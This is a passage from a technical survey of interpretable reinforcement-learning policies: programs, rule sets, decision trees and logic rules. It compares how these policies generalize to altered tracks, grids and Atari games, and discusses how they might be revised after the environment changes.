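For a winding track called Aalborg, it found an accelerator program that sets the target engine-speed reading to 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and to 0.40 otherwise. The three constants are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases. If the car is off the centre line and the engine has been steady at 0.35, the three terms are about 0.199, 0.003 and 0, so the car accelerates gently. If the reading has just risen from 0.34 to 0.35, the third term is −0.488 and the total is negative, so the car stops accelerating.

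The steering program is a single PID controller that aims for the centre line. Together, the two programs use only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position across the track. Neither has any information about the road ahead, so the car can't slow down before a bend. Getting round it must depend largely on a low enough target engine speed. The Aalborg program is more cautious than the one for G-Track-1, the easier track, for which the search produced targets of 0.64 and 0.60.

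A reader can also see that the condition does very little. If the track edges are at −1 and 1, 0.001 is 5 mm on a track 10 m wide, and the car will almost never be that close to the centre line. Programs without conditions were only 0.04 seconds slower on G-Track-1 and about six seconds slower on Aalborg.

### How the search finds a program

Changing one constant in a driving program can turn a complete lap into a crash, so the reward gives a search little guidance. The researchers' algorithm, NDPS (neurally directed program search), gets around this by imitating a neural driver:

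1. Train a network to drive with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. List program templates with blanks for the constants, shortest first. Fill in the blanks by Bayesian optimization, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which values to try next. The aim is to match the network's actions.
3. Drive the best imitators on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
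4. Drive a lap with the current program and add the network's labels to the data, as in DAgger.
5. Generate programs with a similar structure, tune their constants, and move to the one closest to the network.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops improving.

Without step 4, or without the restriction to PID controllers, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish the race. When it had no network to imitate, it found a program for G-Track-1 that took over two minutes per lap, but none for Aalborg.

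NDPS has the same weakness as VIPER, in that the network learns without regard to what the simpler policy can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with PROPEL, which alternates between the two kinds of policy. It starts from a simple program π, such as a slow hand-written controller. It then trains a network f to add a small correction, so that the car follows

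h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

with π held fixed and λ small. Next it fits a new program to imitate h, discards the correction and starts again from the new program. The network never moves far from something the language can express, so less gets lost in each copy.

They prove that after T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best possible program by at most a constant times (σ√(1/T + ε) + β). Here ε is the error in copying, and σ and β are the noise and bias in the estimated direction of improvement. Copying errors therefore don't accumulate from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong assumption for a racing car.

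PROPEL trained much more reliably. On Ruudskogen, another winding track, 68% of the neural drivers crashed even after training there, compared with 16% of PROPEL's programs. On the easiest of its five tracks, the median lap was 94 seconds for PROPEL and 108 for NDPS, while the hand-written starting program took 313.

### Programs finish where networks crash

On G-Track-1, the NDPS program completed a lap in 61 seconds and the network in 54. Verma and colleagues then ran both, unchanged, on two other tracks of comparable difficulty. The program finished both tracks, while the network crashed after 1,608 m on one and 1,902 m on the other. The same happened with the policies trained on Aalborg. The program was also more robust to sensor faults. When the engine-speed and position sensors each gave no reading half the time, the program drove 1,976 m on G-Track-1 before crashing and the network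 drove 21 m.

The PROPEL experiments tested more combinations, with 25 training runs for each. The researchers trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, which makes 20 pairs. In 10 pairs, at least half of the programs finished a lap. At least half of the networks did so in only two of those pairs, but in both they were faster than the programs. In the remaining 10 pairs, most programs and most networks crashed.

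These counts exaggerate the difference, because most of the networks trained on the two hardest tracks couldn't finish a lap even there. If we exclude programs and networks trained on those two tracks, the programs succeed in 5 of 12 pairs and the networks in 2. Programs trained on the two easiest tracks mostly crashed on all three harder ones. The Aalborg programs got round the easiest track but took 201 seconds, more than twice as long as programs trained there. We would expect these results if the programs finished new tracks because they drove slowly.

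### A more cautious network

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested that explanation by making the network drive more slowly. The reward at each step is

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Every term contains V, so driving faster raises the reward only while β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. Suppose the car points straight along the track, and d runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. With β = 1, speed pays anywhere on the track, but with β = 0.5 it pays only in the middle half.

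Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5 and trained 30 networks on G-Track-1 and 15 on Aalborg. Only 13 of the 30 and 4 of the 15 learned to complete a lap, and the researchers tested those on the new tracks. The table compares their lap times with the original ones. The percentages show what share of the tested networks finished.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
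| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

Changing one number in the reward was therefore enough for most of the networks that learned their own track to finish unfamiliar ones. The Aalborg networks were also faster than the program on all three tracks. However, the 100% figure comes from only four networks. If each had a 50% chance of finishing, all four would finish one time in sixteen. The evidence for the programs is no stronger, since it comes from three training runs.

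The low success rate in training is a drawback, but it doesn't make the networks that succeed less useful, because a developer can see which networks fail on the training track and discard them.

Speed doesn't fully explain the results in the table. On G-Track-1, the program was 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks, yet it finished both new tracks in all three runs, while about a quarter of the networks failed on one track and nearly a third on the other. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would lose their advantage if the search found faster ones. They don't test this, but results in the PROPEL paper weakly support it. Its decision trees were faster than the PID programs on all five tracks and generalized less well, though still better than the networks. But the trees differ from the programs in more than speed, so something else may explain why they generalized less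 well.

Other neural drivers have also handled unfamiliar conditions. Grooten (2026) reports in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* that a single learned policy could race 100 vehicles it had not trained with in the simulator Gran Turismo 7, without being told how each one differed. The new vehicles changed the dynamics, whereas the TORCS tests changed the track.

### Small grids and large ones

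The second well-known result comes from Karel, a grid world where an agent moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Its programs can use loops, conditions and five simple predicates, such as "the square in front is clear". *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a system that finds these programs from reward alone.

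LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train two networks. One turns a program into a list of numbers, and the other turns the list back into a program. Training gives programs that behave alike similar lists, even if their text differs, as with "repeat twice: move" and "move, move". To solve a task, LEAPS samples many lists, decodes each into a program, runs the programs, and then samples new lists near those of the best programs. The networks don't need retraining for a new task.

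Trivedi and colleagues ran programs found on 8×8 or 12×12 grids on 100×100 grids. On two tasks, climbing a staircase and finding the way through a maze, the programs kept a perfect score of 1, while every alternative scored 0.10 or less. One alternative, a convolutional network that took the whole grid as its input, couldn't accept a larger grid, so the researchers retrained it from scratch at the new size. It scored 0 because it failed to learn on the large grid, so its score doesn't measure how well it generalizes from a small one.

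Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a small network the same local predicates as the programs, plus its own last action. The last action matters because the predicates can be identical in situations that require different moves. On a staircase that rises to the right, for instance, this rule is enough:

- If the square in front is blocked, turn left.
- If it is clear and the last action was a turn, move forward.
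- If it is clear and the last action was a move, turn right.

The rule works on a staircase of any length. Without the last action, the second and third lines would be impossible to tell apart. The table shows average scores on the small training grids and the 100×100 grids.

| Task | LEAPS, small | LEAPS, large | Small network, small | Small network, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
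| Escape the maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect from four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect from every square | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. On the last task, both the network and the programs failed to transfer to the large grid.

Limiting the observations alone was not enough. Trivedi and colleagues had tested a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, with the same predicates as LEAPS. It scored 0.04 on the large maze and had not learned to climb even the small staircase. The simpler network was easier to train, and Rajabpour and colleagues tuned it by choosing from 216 combinations of settings. The original comparison therefore mixed the effect of using a program with the effects of observations, network design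 and tuning.

Local predicates help because they mean the same thing on a grid of any size. An agent that senses only the neighbouring squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in both small and large mazes. This makes the vocabulary at least as important as the program. People chose the five predicates, and a network that uses them benefits from that choice too. But even a good vocabulary has limits. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even unlimited data and computation teach an agent only the training task. If the new task is too different, no learning algorithm can make up for the difference.

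### Where programs may still have an advantage

Rajabpour and colleagues also tested a parking task, in which a car has to leave a space between two others. The gap was 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the tests. The programs were small state machines, which switch between fixed driving actions when a condition becomes true. Their success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the tests, while that of the networks fell from 86% to 18%. The programs' rate fell much less, but it started lower, and the networks still did slightly better in the tests. The best argument for the programs is that 2 of 30 solved every test case, while none of the 15 networks did.

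Programs might have a clearer advantage in tasks that need a kind of memory networks struggle to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues propose a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall no longer works reliably. To find the shortest route, the agent must remember where it has been. A program can do this with a stack, which returns the newest item first, or a queue, which returns the oldest first. Their search, which used a language model to propose code, found breadth-first search. This standard route-finding method explores squares in order of distance and keeps the unexplored ones in a queue. It solved every test maze at both 20×20 and 100×100, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

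This experiment has the same kind of confound that the paper criticises in earlier work. The paper describes a task in which the agent senses only the squares around it, but the winning program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, and plans its route on this full map before moving. The result shows that a program with a queue can generalize to larger mazes, but not how much of its advantage came from the queue rather than the map.

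*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper, more usefully divides out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, meaning generalization to conditions unlike those in training, into two requirements. The representation must be able to express a policy that generalizes, and the search must be able to find it. On the racing and Karel tasks, programs and networks could both express good policies, and changing the reward or the observations helped training find them. The braking rule, by contrast, could not express the right policy for a wet road.

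These experiments undermine the broad claim that programs generalize better because they are programs. They do show that PROPEL's programs trained more reliably than its networks, and that the G-Track-1 program combined speed with successful transfer. Nobody has repeated the faulty-sensor test with a cautious network.

### After the crash

None of these experiments updates a policy after the change, so they measure only robustness. The results don't show whether a program that crashes is easier to repair than a network that crashes.

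Running NDPS again would first require a new teacher, as with a distilled tree, and here that would be a neural driver for the new track. LEAPS might take less work to update, since it could search again without retraining its networks, but it would still have to run many candidate programs in the changed environment. The simplest repair would be to lower the target engine speed in the G-Track-1 program by hand, from about 0.6 towards the 0.4 that worked on Aalborg.

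The closest evidence on such repairs comes from Trivedi and colleagues, who asked people to improve LEAPS programs that had scored poorly on three Karel tasks. Participants raised the reward by an average of 97% with three edits and 125% with five. The environment hadn't changed, so they were correcting faults left by the original search. The paper's acknowledgements thank only three people for taking part.

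## Rule sets and trees that keep growing during use

People edited the LEAPS programs by hand, but some learning algorithms make similar edits automatically because they train the rule set or tree directly. They have no teacher network to retrain, so in principle they could keep revising a readable policy for as long as it is in use. But most of the experiments stop before the environment changes, and a policy that keeps growing can become too long to read.

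### XCS, a population of rules

Stewart Wilson introduced XCS in 1995. It is a learning classifier system, a program that learns a population of if–then rules by trial and error. Each rule has a condition, an action, and a prediction of the payoff for taking that action when the condition holds. In the simplest version, the state is a string of bits, and a condition gives 0, 1 or # ("either") for each bit. If the bits for our car mean "obstacle within 10 m", "fast" and "wipers on", the rule "1##: brake" predicts the payoff for braking near an obstacle at any speed, whether or not the wipers are on.

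In its usual form, XCS works as follows:

1. Find every rule that matches the current state. If an action has no matching rule, create one by copying the state and replacing some of its bits with #. This is called covering.
2. Predict the payoff of each action by averaging the predictions of its matching rules, with more weight on the fitter rules.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction, or sometimes a random one to explore.
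4. Compute the payoff P, which is the reward plus γ times the best prediction in the next state. For each matching rule with the chosen action, move the prediction p towards P by β(P − p), where β is the learning rate. Move the rule's error estimate ε towards |P − p| in the same way.
5. Convert each error into an accuracy, and move the rule's fitness towards its share of the total accuracy among those rules.
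6. From time to time, run a genetic algorithm. It copies two fit rules, mixes their conditions, changes a few symbols at random and adds the results to the population. If the population exceeds its limit, XCS deletes some rules, mostly unfit ones.
7. If an accurate, well-tested rule covers every case that a more specific rule with the same action covers, merge the specific rule into it. This is called subsumption.

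XCS favours rules that predict their payoff accurately, even if the payoff is low, whereas earlier classifier systems favoured rules that earned high payoffs. A common formula sets a rule's accuracy to 1 if its prediction error ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise to 0.1(ε/ε₀)⁻⁵.

Suppose braking near an obstacle earns 1,000 on a dry road and 0 on a wet one, where the car doesn't stop in time. In a dry month, "1##: brake" predicts 1,000 and is always right. If half the days then turn wet, its prediction and error both settle around 500. With a tolerance of 10, its accuracy drops to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. By changing one symbol, the genetic algorithm can produce "1#0: brake", which predicts 1,000, or "1#1: brake", which predicts 0. Both rules are accurate, so both survive. XCS has then split the original rule by whether the wipers are on, without anyone editing it. The car still can't brake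 earlier, because no bit refers to a distance longer than 10 m.

### After the payoffs change

Storing accurate rules for bad actions takes up space, but it can speed up recovery. For example, in a single choice between NovGrid's two keys, where the yellow key opens the door, XCS keeps one rule that predicts 1,000 for taking the yellow key and another that predicts 0 for taking the blue one. When the lock changes to fit the blue key, XCS only has to correct the predictions of these existing rules. With β = 0.2, each attempt moves a prediction a fifth of the way to its new value. After four attempts with each key, the predictions are 410 for yellow and 590 for blue, so XCS prefers the blue key.

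This depends on exploration. If XCS always took the action with the highest prediction, it would never try the blue key, because the prediction for yellow approaches 0 without going below it. The errors of both rules also take about thirty attempts to fall back below the tolerance. Until then, XCS treats them as inaccurate, and newer rules could displace them.

Hartley (1999), in *Accuracy-based fitness allows similar performance to humans*, reported that accuracy-based fitness gave results similar to people's on classification tasks, in both static and changing environments. This supports the idea that accuracy-based rules can adapt to change. But classification has no long chains of actions, so the result is weak evidence of how these rules would perform on tasks where the reward arrives many steps later.

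The population is also hard to read. In a standard test with six input bits, two bits select which of the other four is the correct answer. Sixteen rules are enough to predict the payoff of every answer in every state, but experimenters typically give XCS room for 400. Subsumption removes many surplus rules once learning settles. After the environment changes, the genetic algorithm starts producing trial rules again, so the population is hardest to read when someone may want to know what the system is doing.

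### Adding a branch only when it pays

In a decision tree, each state follows a single path, so a reader doesn't have to combine overlapping rules. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, introduced an algorithm that grows a tree during reinforcement learning and tries to keep it small. The tree starts as a single leaf. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest one. It also keeps statistics on possible splits, including the Q-values that each half would have. The estimated gain from a split is

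V × [v₁(max Q₁ − Q) + v₂(max Q₂ − Q)]

where V is how often the agent reaches the leaf, v₁ and v₂ are the shares of those visits that would go to each half, max Q₁ and max Q₂ are the best Q-values in each half, and Q is the leaf's current value for the action just taken. Suppose the agent spends half its time in a leaf, and a split would improve the value by 10 in 40% of those visits and by nothing in the rest. The estimated gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.

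The algorithm splits the leaf only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slightly after every step without a split and returns to its starting value after each split. This reset gives the algorithm time to learn Q-values for the new leaves before the tree grows again.

Roth and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with an older method by Larry Pyeatt, which splits a leaf when the changes in its Q-values seem to come from two different distributions. Each method had ten runs of 500,000 steps.

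| Method | Average nodes | Average return | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.73 | 59.05 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for return | 20.2 | −18.59 | 0.45 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 | 26.50 |

The seven-node trees were nearly as good as the larger ones when training succeeded. One of the ten runs failed, and the other nine averaged −18.8. When the researchers forced Pyeatt's method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its return fell to about −103.

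The limit on size depends partly on when training stops. In the size setting, the threshold starts at ten million and falls by 0.01% per step, so it takes about 161,000 steps to reach 1. If a useful split is worth about 1, only three splits fit into 500,000 steps, and three splits make exactly seven nodes. If the algorithm kept running, the threshold would keep falling until another split passed, however small its benefit, and the method never removes splits.

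The same delay would matter after the environment changes. A leaf can switch to another action as soon as its Q-values have changed enough, but the tree might not add a new test until the threshold comes down. Roth and colleagues didn't change the environment, so how well the tree recovers is unknown. Their example of adaptation is a manual edit, in which the owner of a household robot goes on a diet and changes the relevant part of the robot's policy.

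### How much data justifies a split

Conservative Q-Improvement estimates how much a split will help, but it doesn't calculate how reliable the estimate is. Hoeffding trees do calculate the reliability of their estimates, but they learn to predict labels rather than choose actions. They were designed for data streams, where examples arrive too quickly to store.

They rely on a result from statistics. Take n independent observations from the same source, all within a range of width R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed average is too high by no more than

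ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n))

A Hoeffding tree compares the two best tests for a leaf and splits on the better one once its lead is greater than ε. With R = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷ and n = 1,000, ε is about 0.09. A lead of 0.12 would then be enough to split, whereas a lead of 0.05 would require about 3,200 examples. (The usual score for a test is not a simple average, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.)

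The guarantee limits the risk of error from an unrepresentative sample, but it assumes that the source of the examples doesn't change. Suppose "speed above 8" scores 0.12 higher than "distance below 10" on dry roads and 0.12 lower on wet ones. If the roads stay dry, the tree splits on speed after about 560 examples, and the basic algorithm never revises that split. If rain starts after 500 examples, before the tree has split, the dry examples still count in favour of speed. The tree then needs about 1,580 wet examples to split on distance, compared with about 560 if the dry examples were discarded.

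To deal with this, adaptive versions keep scoring the tests at nodes that have already split. One of them, CVFDT, bases the scores on a sliding window of recent examples. If another test now looks better, the algorithm grows a new subtree beside the old one. The old subtree stays in use while both receive the same examples, and the new one replaces it if it becomes more accurate. The Hoeffding adaptive tree works similarly but uses a change detector at each node instead of a fixed window. Both can therefore remove an old split near the top of the tree.

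These methods are for prediction and may not work as well for control. In a data stream, the correct label arrives whatever the tree predicted, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Records of late braking therefore don't show how well a subtree that brakes earlier would have done. To find out, someone has to let the new subtree control the car or test it in a model of the environment. The policy also affects which states the agent visits, so the examples aren't independent. And Q-values change as the agent improves, which could set off a change detector even if the environment hasn't changed.

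### What "online" means in newer systems

Several recent papers describe readable policies that learn online, which could mean that the policy adapts after deployment. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, use the word for an evolutionary search that tries out rule lists in the environment instead of learning from recorded data. The search starts with 200 random lists and runs each for five episodes. It scores them by

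fitness = average return − λ × number of predicates

so a larger λ favours shorter lists. The best lists become parents. The search joins the top of one to the bottom of another, and changes, adds or removes rules, up to a maximum number. It also fills an archive with the best list found for each combination of length and average threshold.

On CartPole, BASIL found a perfect policy in five generations and under four seconds. The policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. DQN, a standard neural method that learns Q-values, took 63 seconds. On MountainCar, BASIL scored −88.7 in a typical run and DQN scored −108.2.

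As with SYMPOL, the short computing time depends on a fast simulator. Five generations of 200 lists, with five episodes per list in each generation, take about 5,000 episodes, whereas DQN needed 360. On MountainCar the figures are about 7,000 and 460.

Shahnazari and colleagues suggest that BASIL can respond to changing conditions, but they tested it on three tasks that didn't change. Its archive of rule lists might help after a change, because trying a few stored lists would take far fewer episodes than a new search. However, the archive sorts lists by their length and thresholds, so a list's position doesn't indicate whether it suits a new condition, such as a wet road.

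The system in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also revises its rules as experience comes in. It has a separate set of weighted rules for each action and estimates the action's Q-value by adding the weights of the rules whose conditions hold. On MountainCar, for example, one rule adds 3.124 to the value of pushing left if the position is at least −0.346. Another adds 1.585 if the position is at least −0.395 and the car is moving left. A car moving left at position −0.3 satisfies both rules, so the value of pushing left is about 4.7 plus the weights of any other rules that apply.

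The number of rules stays fixed. To update a set, the algorithm removes the rule with the smallest absolute weight and recalculates the other weights. It then adds the rule that best accounts for the remaining error and recalculates all the weights. It keeps the swap only if the total error falls.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, combine a rule-based actor, which chooses the actions, with a neural network critic, which estimates how good the outcomes are. They report that the system matches or exceeds representative learning methods in seven environments. As in SYMPOL, the network only guides training.

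Both systems change their rules during training, and the published results compare performance on benchmark tasks rather than recovery after a task changes. If the actor-critic system were to adapt during use, its critic would have to keep learning too. Until the critic had learned the new values, its outdated estimates could make the rules worse.

### Keeping the policy short

A system that only adds rules or splits will eventually become too large for a person to understand. If each change in conditions leads to three new splits, a seven-node tree has 67 nodes after ten changes. Some of the old tests may no longer affect any decision, but a reader has to follow both of their branches to find out. Refitting the whole tree, as with VIPER, avoids this build-up, but it can rearrange parts that someone has already checked.

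A penalty on length doesn't reliably remove the clutter. BASIL's policy for MountainCar has five rules and a default action:

- If the velocity is above 0, push right.
- Otherwise, if the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
- Otherwise, if the position is above 0.30, push right.
- Otherwise, if the position is below 0.60, push left.
- Otherwise, if the velocity is above −0.03, push right.
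- Otherwise, push left.

When the fourth rule is checked, the position can't be above 0.30, so it is always below 0.60, and the fifth rule and the default never apply. The third rule applies only at the car's top speed or beyond the goal, so in practice the policy is to push right if the car is moving right and left otherwise. The policy for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, includes the same predicate twice in one rule and ends with a rule that has the same action as the default.

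A program could delete rules that can never apply, and the policy's decisions would stay the same. Merging two leaves that take the same action also preserves the current decisions, but it may discard useful information, because the leaves can have different Q-values and may need different actions again after the environment next changes.

A fixed cap on the number of rules keeps the policy short but limits what it can express. With ten rules per action, the 2025 rule ensemble did about as well as DQN on MountainCar (−147.7 compared with −147.5). In Taxi, where the agent picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, it scored −21.5, while a plain table of Q-values scored 10.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the low Taxi score to the fixed number of rules. But more rules weren't always better when they tested 5 to 50 per action on MountainCar, where ten gave the highest return and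 fifty the highest success rate.

A cap also makes the system forget rules it may need later. The rule ensemble's training includes a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero unless the data support them. During a long dry spell, a rule for wet roads would match none of the recent examples, so its weight would fall to zero and the algorithm would remove it first. Old examples in the system's memory would delay this only until newer ones replaced them. When the rain came back, the system would have to learn the rule again. Someone could avoid this by storing deleted rules outside the active policy, but they would then have to maintain a second list and find a way to decide when each rule should return.

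## Logic policies on altered games

Most of the rules described so far refer to fixed inputs, such as one car's position or one bit of the state. First-order rules apply to every object of a kind, so policies built from them should keep working after some changes without an update, and people should be able to handle other changes by editing a rule. Researchers have tested both approaches on altered video games.

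### How NUDGE chooses an action

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, which plays games using weighted logic rules. In GetOut, where the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, one rule is "go right if the agent has no key and there is a key to its right". NUDGE chooses each action as follows:

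1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with their types and positions.
2. For each predicate and each combination of objects, a function calculates the probability that the predicate is true. The probability of "close by", for instance, depends on the distance between two objects.
3. NUDGE combines the probabilities of each rule's conditions with the rule's weight, which gives the rule a score between 0 and 1.
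4. If several rules recommend the same action, NUDGE merges their scores v₁, v₂, … into γ log(exp(v₁/γ) + exp(v₂/γ) + …). When γ is small, the result is close to the highest score.
5. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(merged score).

Suppose two rules for going right score 0.8 and 0.2, and the only rule for jumping scores 0.3. With γ = 0.1, the merged score for going right is about 0.80. If these are the only two actions, the agent goes right with 62% probability.

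NUDGE finds its rules by starting with very general ones and adding one condition at a time, keeping the rules that agree best with a trained neural policy. It then adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning with a neural critic. In its most selective setting, it needed only five rules for GetOut.

The agent's behavior depends as much on the rules' weights as on the rules, so reading the rules alone gives a poor idea of what it will do. In Loot, where the agent opens chests with matching keys, NUDGE scored 5.66. When Delfosse and colleagues set every weight to 1, the same rules scored 0.51, about the same as random play.

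### Three altered games

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the trained agents on altered versions of the games without retraining them.

| Change | Edit to NUDGE | NUDGE | Neural policy | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut has a larger world and five enemies | None | 3.60 | −20.88 | −22.5 |
| The chests in Loot have different colours | None | 5.63 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| In 3Fishes, colour decides which fish to eat, not size | One predicate | 3.26 | −0.37 | −0.64 |

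The first two rows measure robustness. In Loot, NUDGE did about as well as before, but in GetOut its score fell because five enemies are much harder to avoid than one.

The third row gives the results for a policy updated by hand. In the original 3Fishes, the agent eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one. In the altered version, it has to eat green fish and avoid red ones. The researchers replaced the predicate "is bigger" with "same colour", and the agent could play the new game immediately.

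This repair needed no new experience, but it depended on a colour predicate that already worked and on a person who knew how the game had changed. The neural policy received no update, so its score shows that it needed one but not how long retraining would take.

### Adding a neural policy

Some behaviour, such as weaving between several moving enemies, is hard to express in rules. *BlendRL* (2024) therefore combines a logic policy, which uses the list of objects, with a neural policy, which uses the pixels. Each policy gives every action a probability, and a blending module mixes the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the module gives the logic policy a weight of 0.75 and the neural policy a weight of 0.25. If the logic policy gives moving up a probability of 0.9 and the neural policy gives it 0.1, the agent moves up with probability 0.7. Language models supply some of the background knowledge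 for the rules and the blending module.

If the agent makes a mistake after the environment changes, the fault could be in the rules, the neural policy or the blending weights. If the neural policy had most of the weight at that moment, reading the rules won't explain much.

### Atari games made easier

Robustness tests often make a task harder, so a lower score might only reflect the extra difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made games easier instead. Their tool, HackAtari, alters a game by changing values in its memory while it runs. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. One version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player.

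In an altered version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Agents that had learned this shortcut did worse when the opponent stopped moving. Heatmaps don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as we would expect if the agent played properly.

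The researchers tested agents from several learning algorithms on 17 games and about 30 variations. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and not at all on the altered ones. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games. IMPALA, which has a larger neural network than the others, kept an average score above expert humans' but lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games that human participants also played.

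About 130 people took part in that comparison, each playing one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. The average score rose from the original to the altered version on 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly on Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chase the player in the altered version, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

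This is good evidence that most of the altered games were no harder, so the agents' losses suggest that they had learned shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because people played the altered version last and part of their improvement may come from practice. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' policies were fixed, so the study doesn't show how quickly the agents would have recovered with more training.

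Agents that take a list of objects as input did better. Changes of colour barely affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance badly. SCoBots, which uses decision trees whose tests compare objects, had the smallest performance loss of any agent, about 20% overall.

### Rules that choose a skill

NUDGE's rules choose individual joystick actions, so a complicated game requires many rules. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number with NEXUS. Its rules choose a skill, and a neural network trained for that skill chooses the joystick action.

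In Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and surfaces for oxygen. NEXUS has one network for fighting, one for rescuing divers and one for surfacing, each with its own reward. The fighting network gets 1 point when the game score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life. All three networks learn from every step of play, whichever is in control.

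In the symbolic form of NEXUS, exactly one rule applies at a time:

- If oxygen is low or the submarine has all the divers it can carry, surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue divers.
- Otherwise, fight.

In the neuro-symbolic form, the rules only decide which skills are available:

- Fighting is always available.
- Rescuing is available if there is a diver to rescue.
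- Surfacing is available if oxygen is low or the submarine has all its divers.

A learned Q-function then estimates the return from each available skill, and NEXUS uses the skill with the highest estimate. If an enemy and a diver are both nearby, the agent can fight or rescue the diver, depending on the situation. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the Q-function's choice with a random choice among the available skills, the agents did clearly worse in both Seaquest and Kangaroo.

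The symbolic rules guarantee that low oxygen always triggers the surfacing skill, while the neuro-symbolic rules guarantee only that the submarine won't use that skill without a reason. In practice, the submarine with neuro-symbolic rules surfaced in about 70% of the steps where surfacing was available.

The symbolic and neuro-symbolic forms also differ in how easily people can edit them. Suppose the submarine started to use oxygen twice as fast. In the symbolic form, someone could raise the threshold for "oxygen is low" so that the surfacing skill takes over earlier. In the neuro-symbolic form, the same edit would make surfacing available earlier, but the submarine might keep fighting because the Q-function's estimates were learned at the old rate. The Q-function would probably need more training before the edit had its full effect.

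Adding a skill would take more work in either form, because someone would have to write a new reward and train a new network. Each Atari agent trained for 200 million frames. The training method doesn't store old experience, so the new network would have to learn from fresh play.

### What the rule counts leave out

Emunds and colleagues compare the size of the policies for Seaquest.

| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
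|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The comparison is uneven because NUDGE's rules specify actions such as "fire left", while NEXUS's rules stop at "fight" and the count excludes the networks that control steering and shooting. For the neuro-symbolic form, the count also excludes the Q-function. That form looks the simplest in the table, although its rules explain less of each decision than those of the symbolic form.

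The figure of 23.56 assumes that a reader goes through NUDGE's rules from top to bottom, stops at the first one that applies, and is equally likely to stop at any of the 16. But NUDGE scores all its rules and combines the results, so a person would have to evaluate all 46 conditions and know the weights to work out its action exactly.

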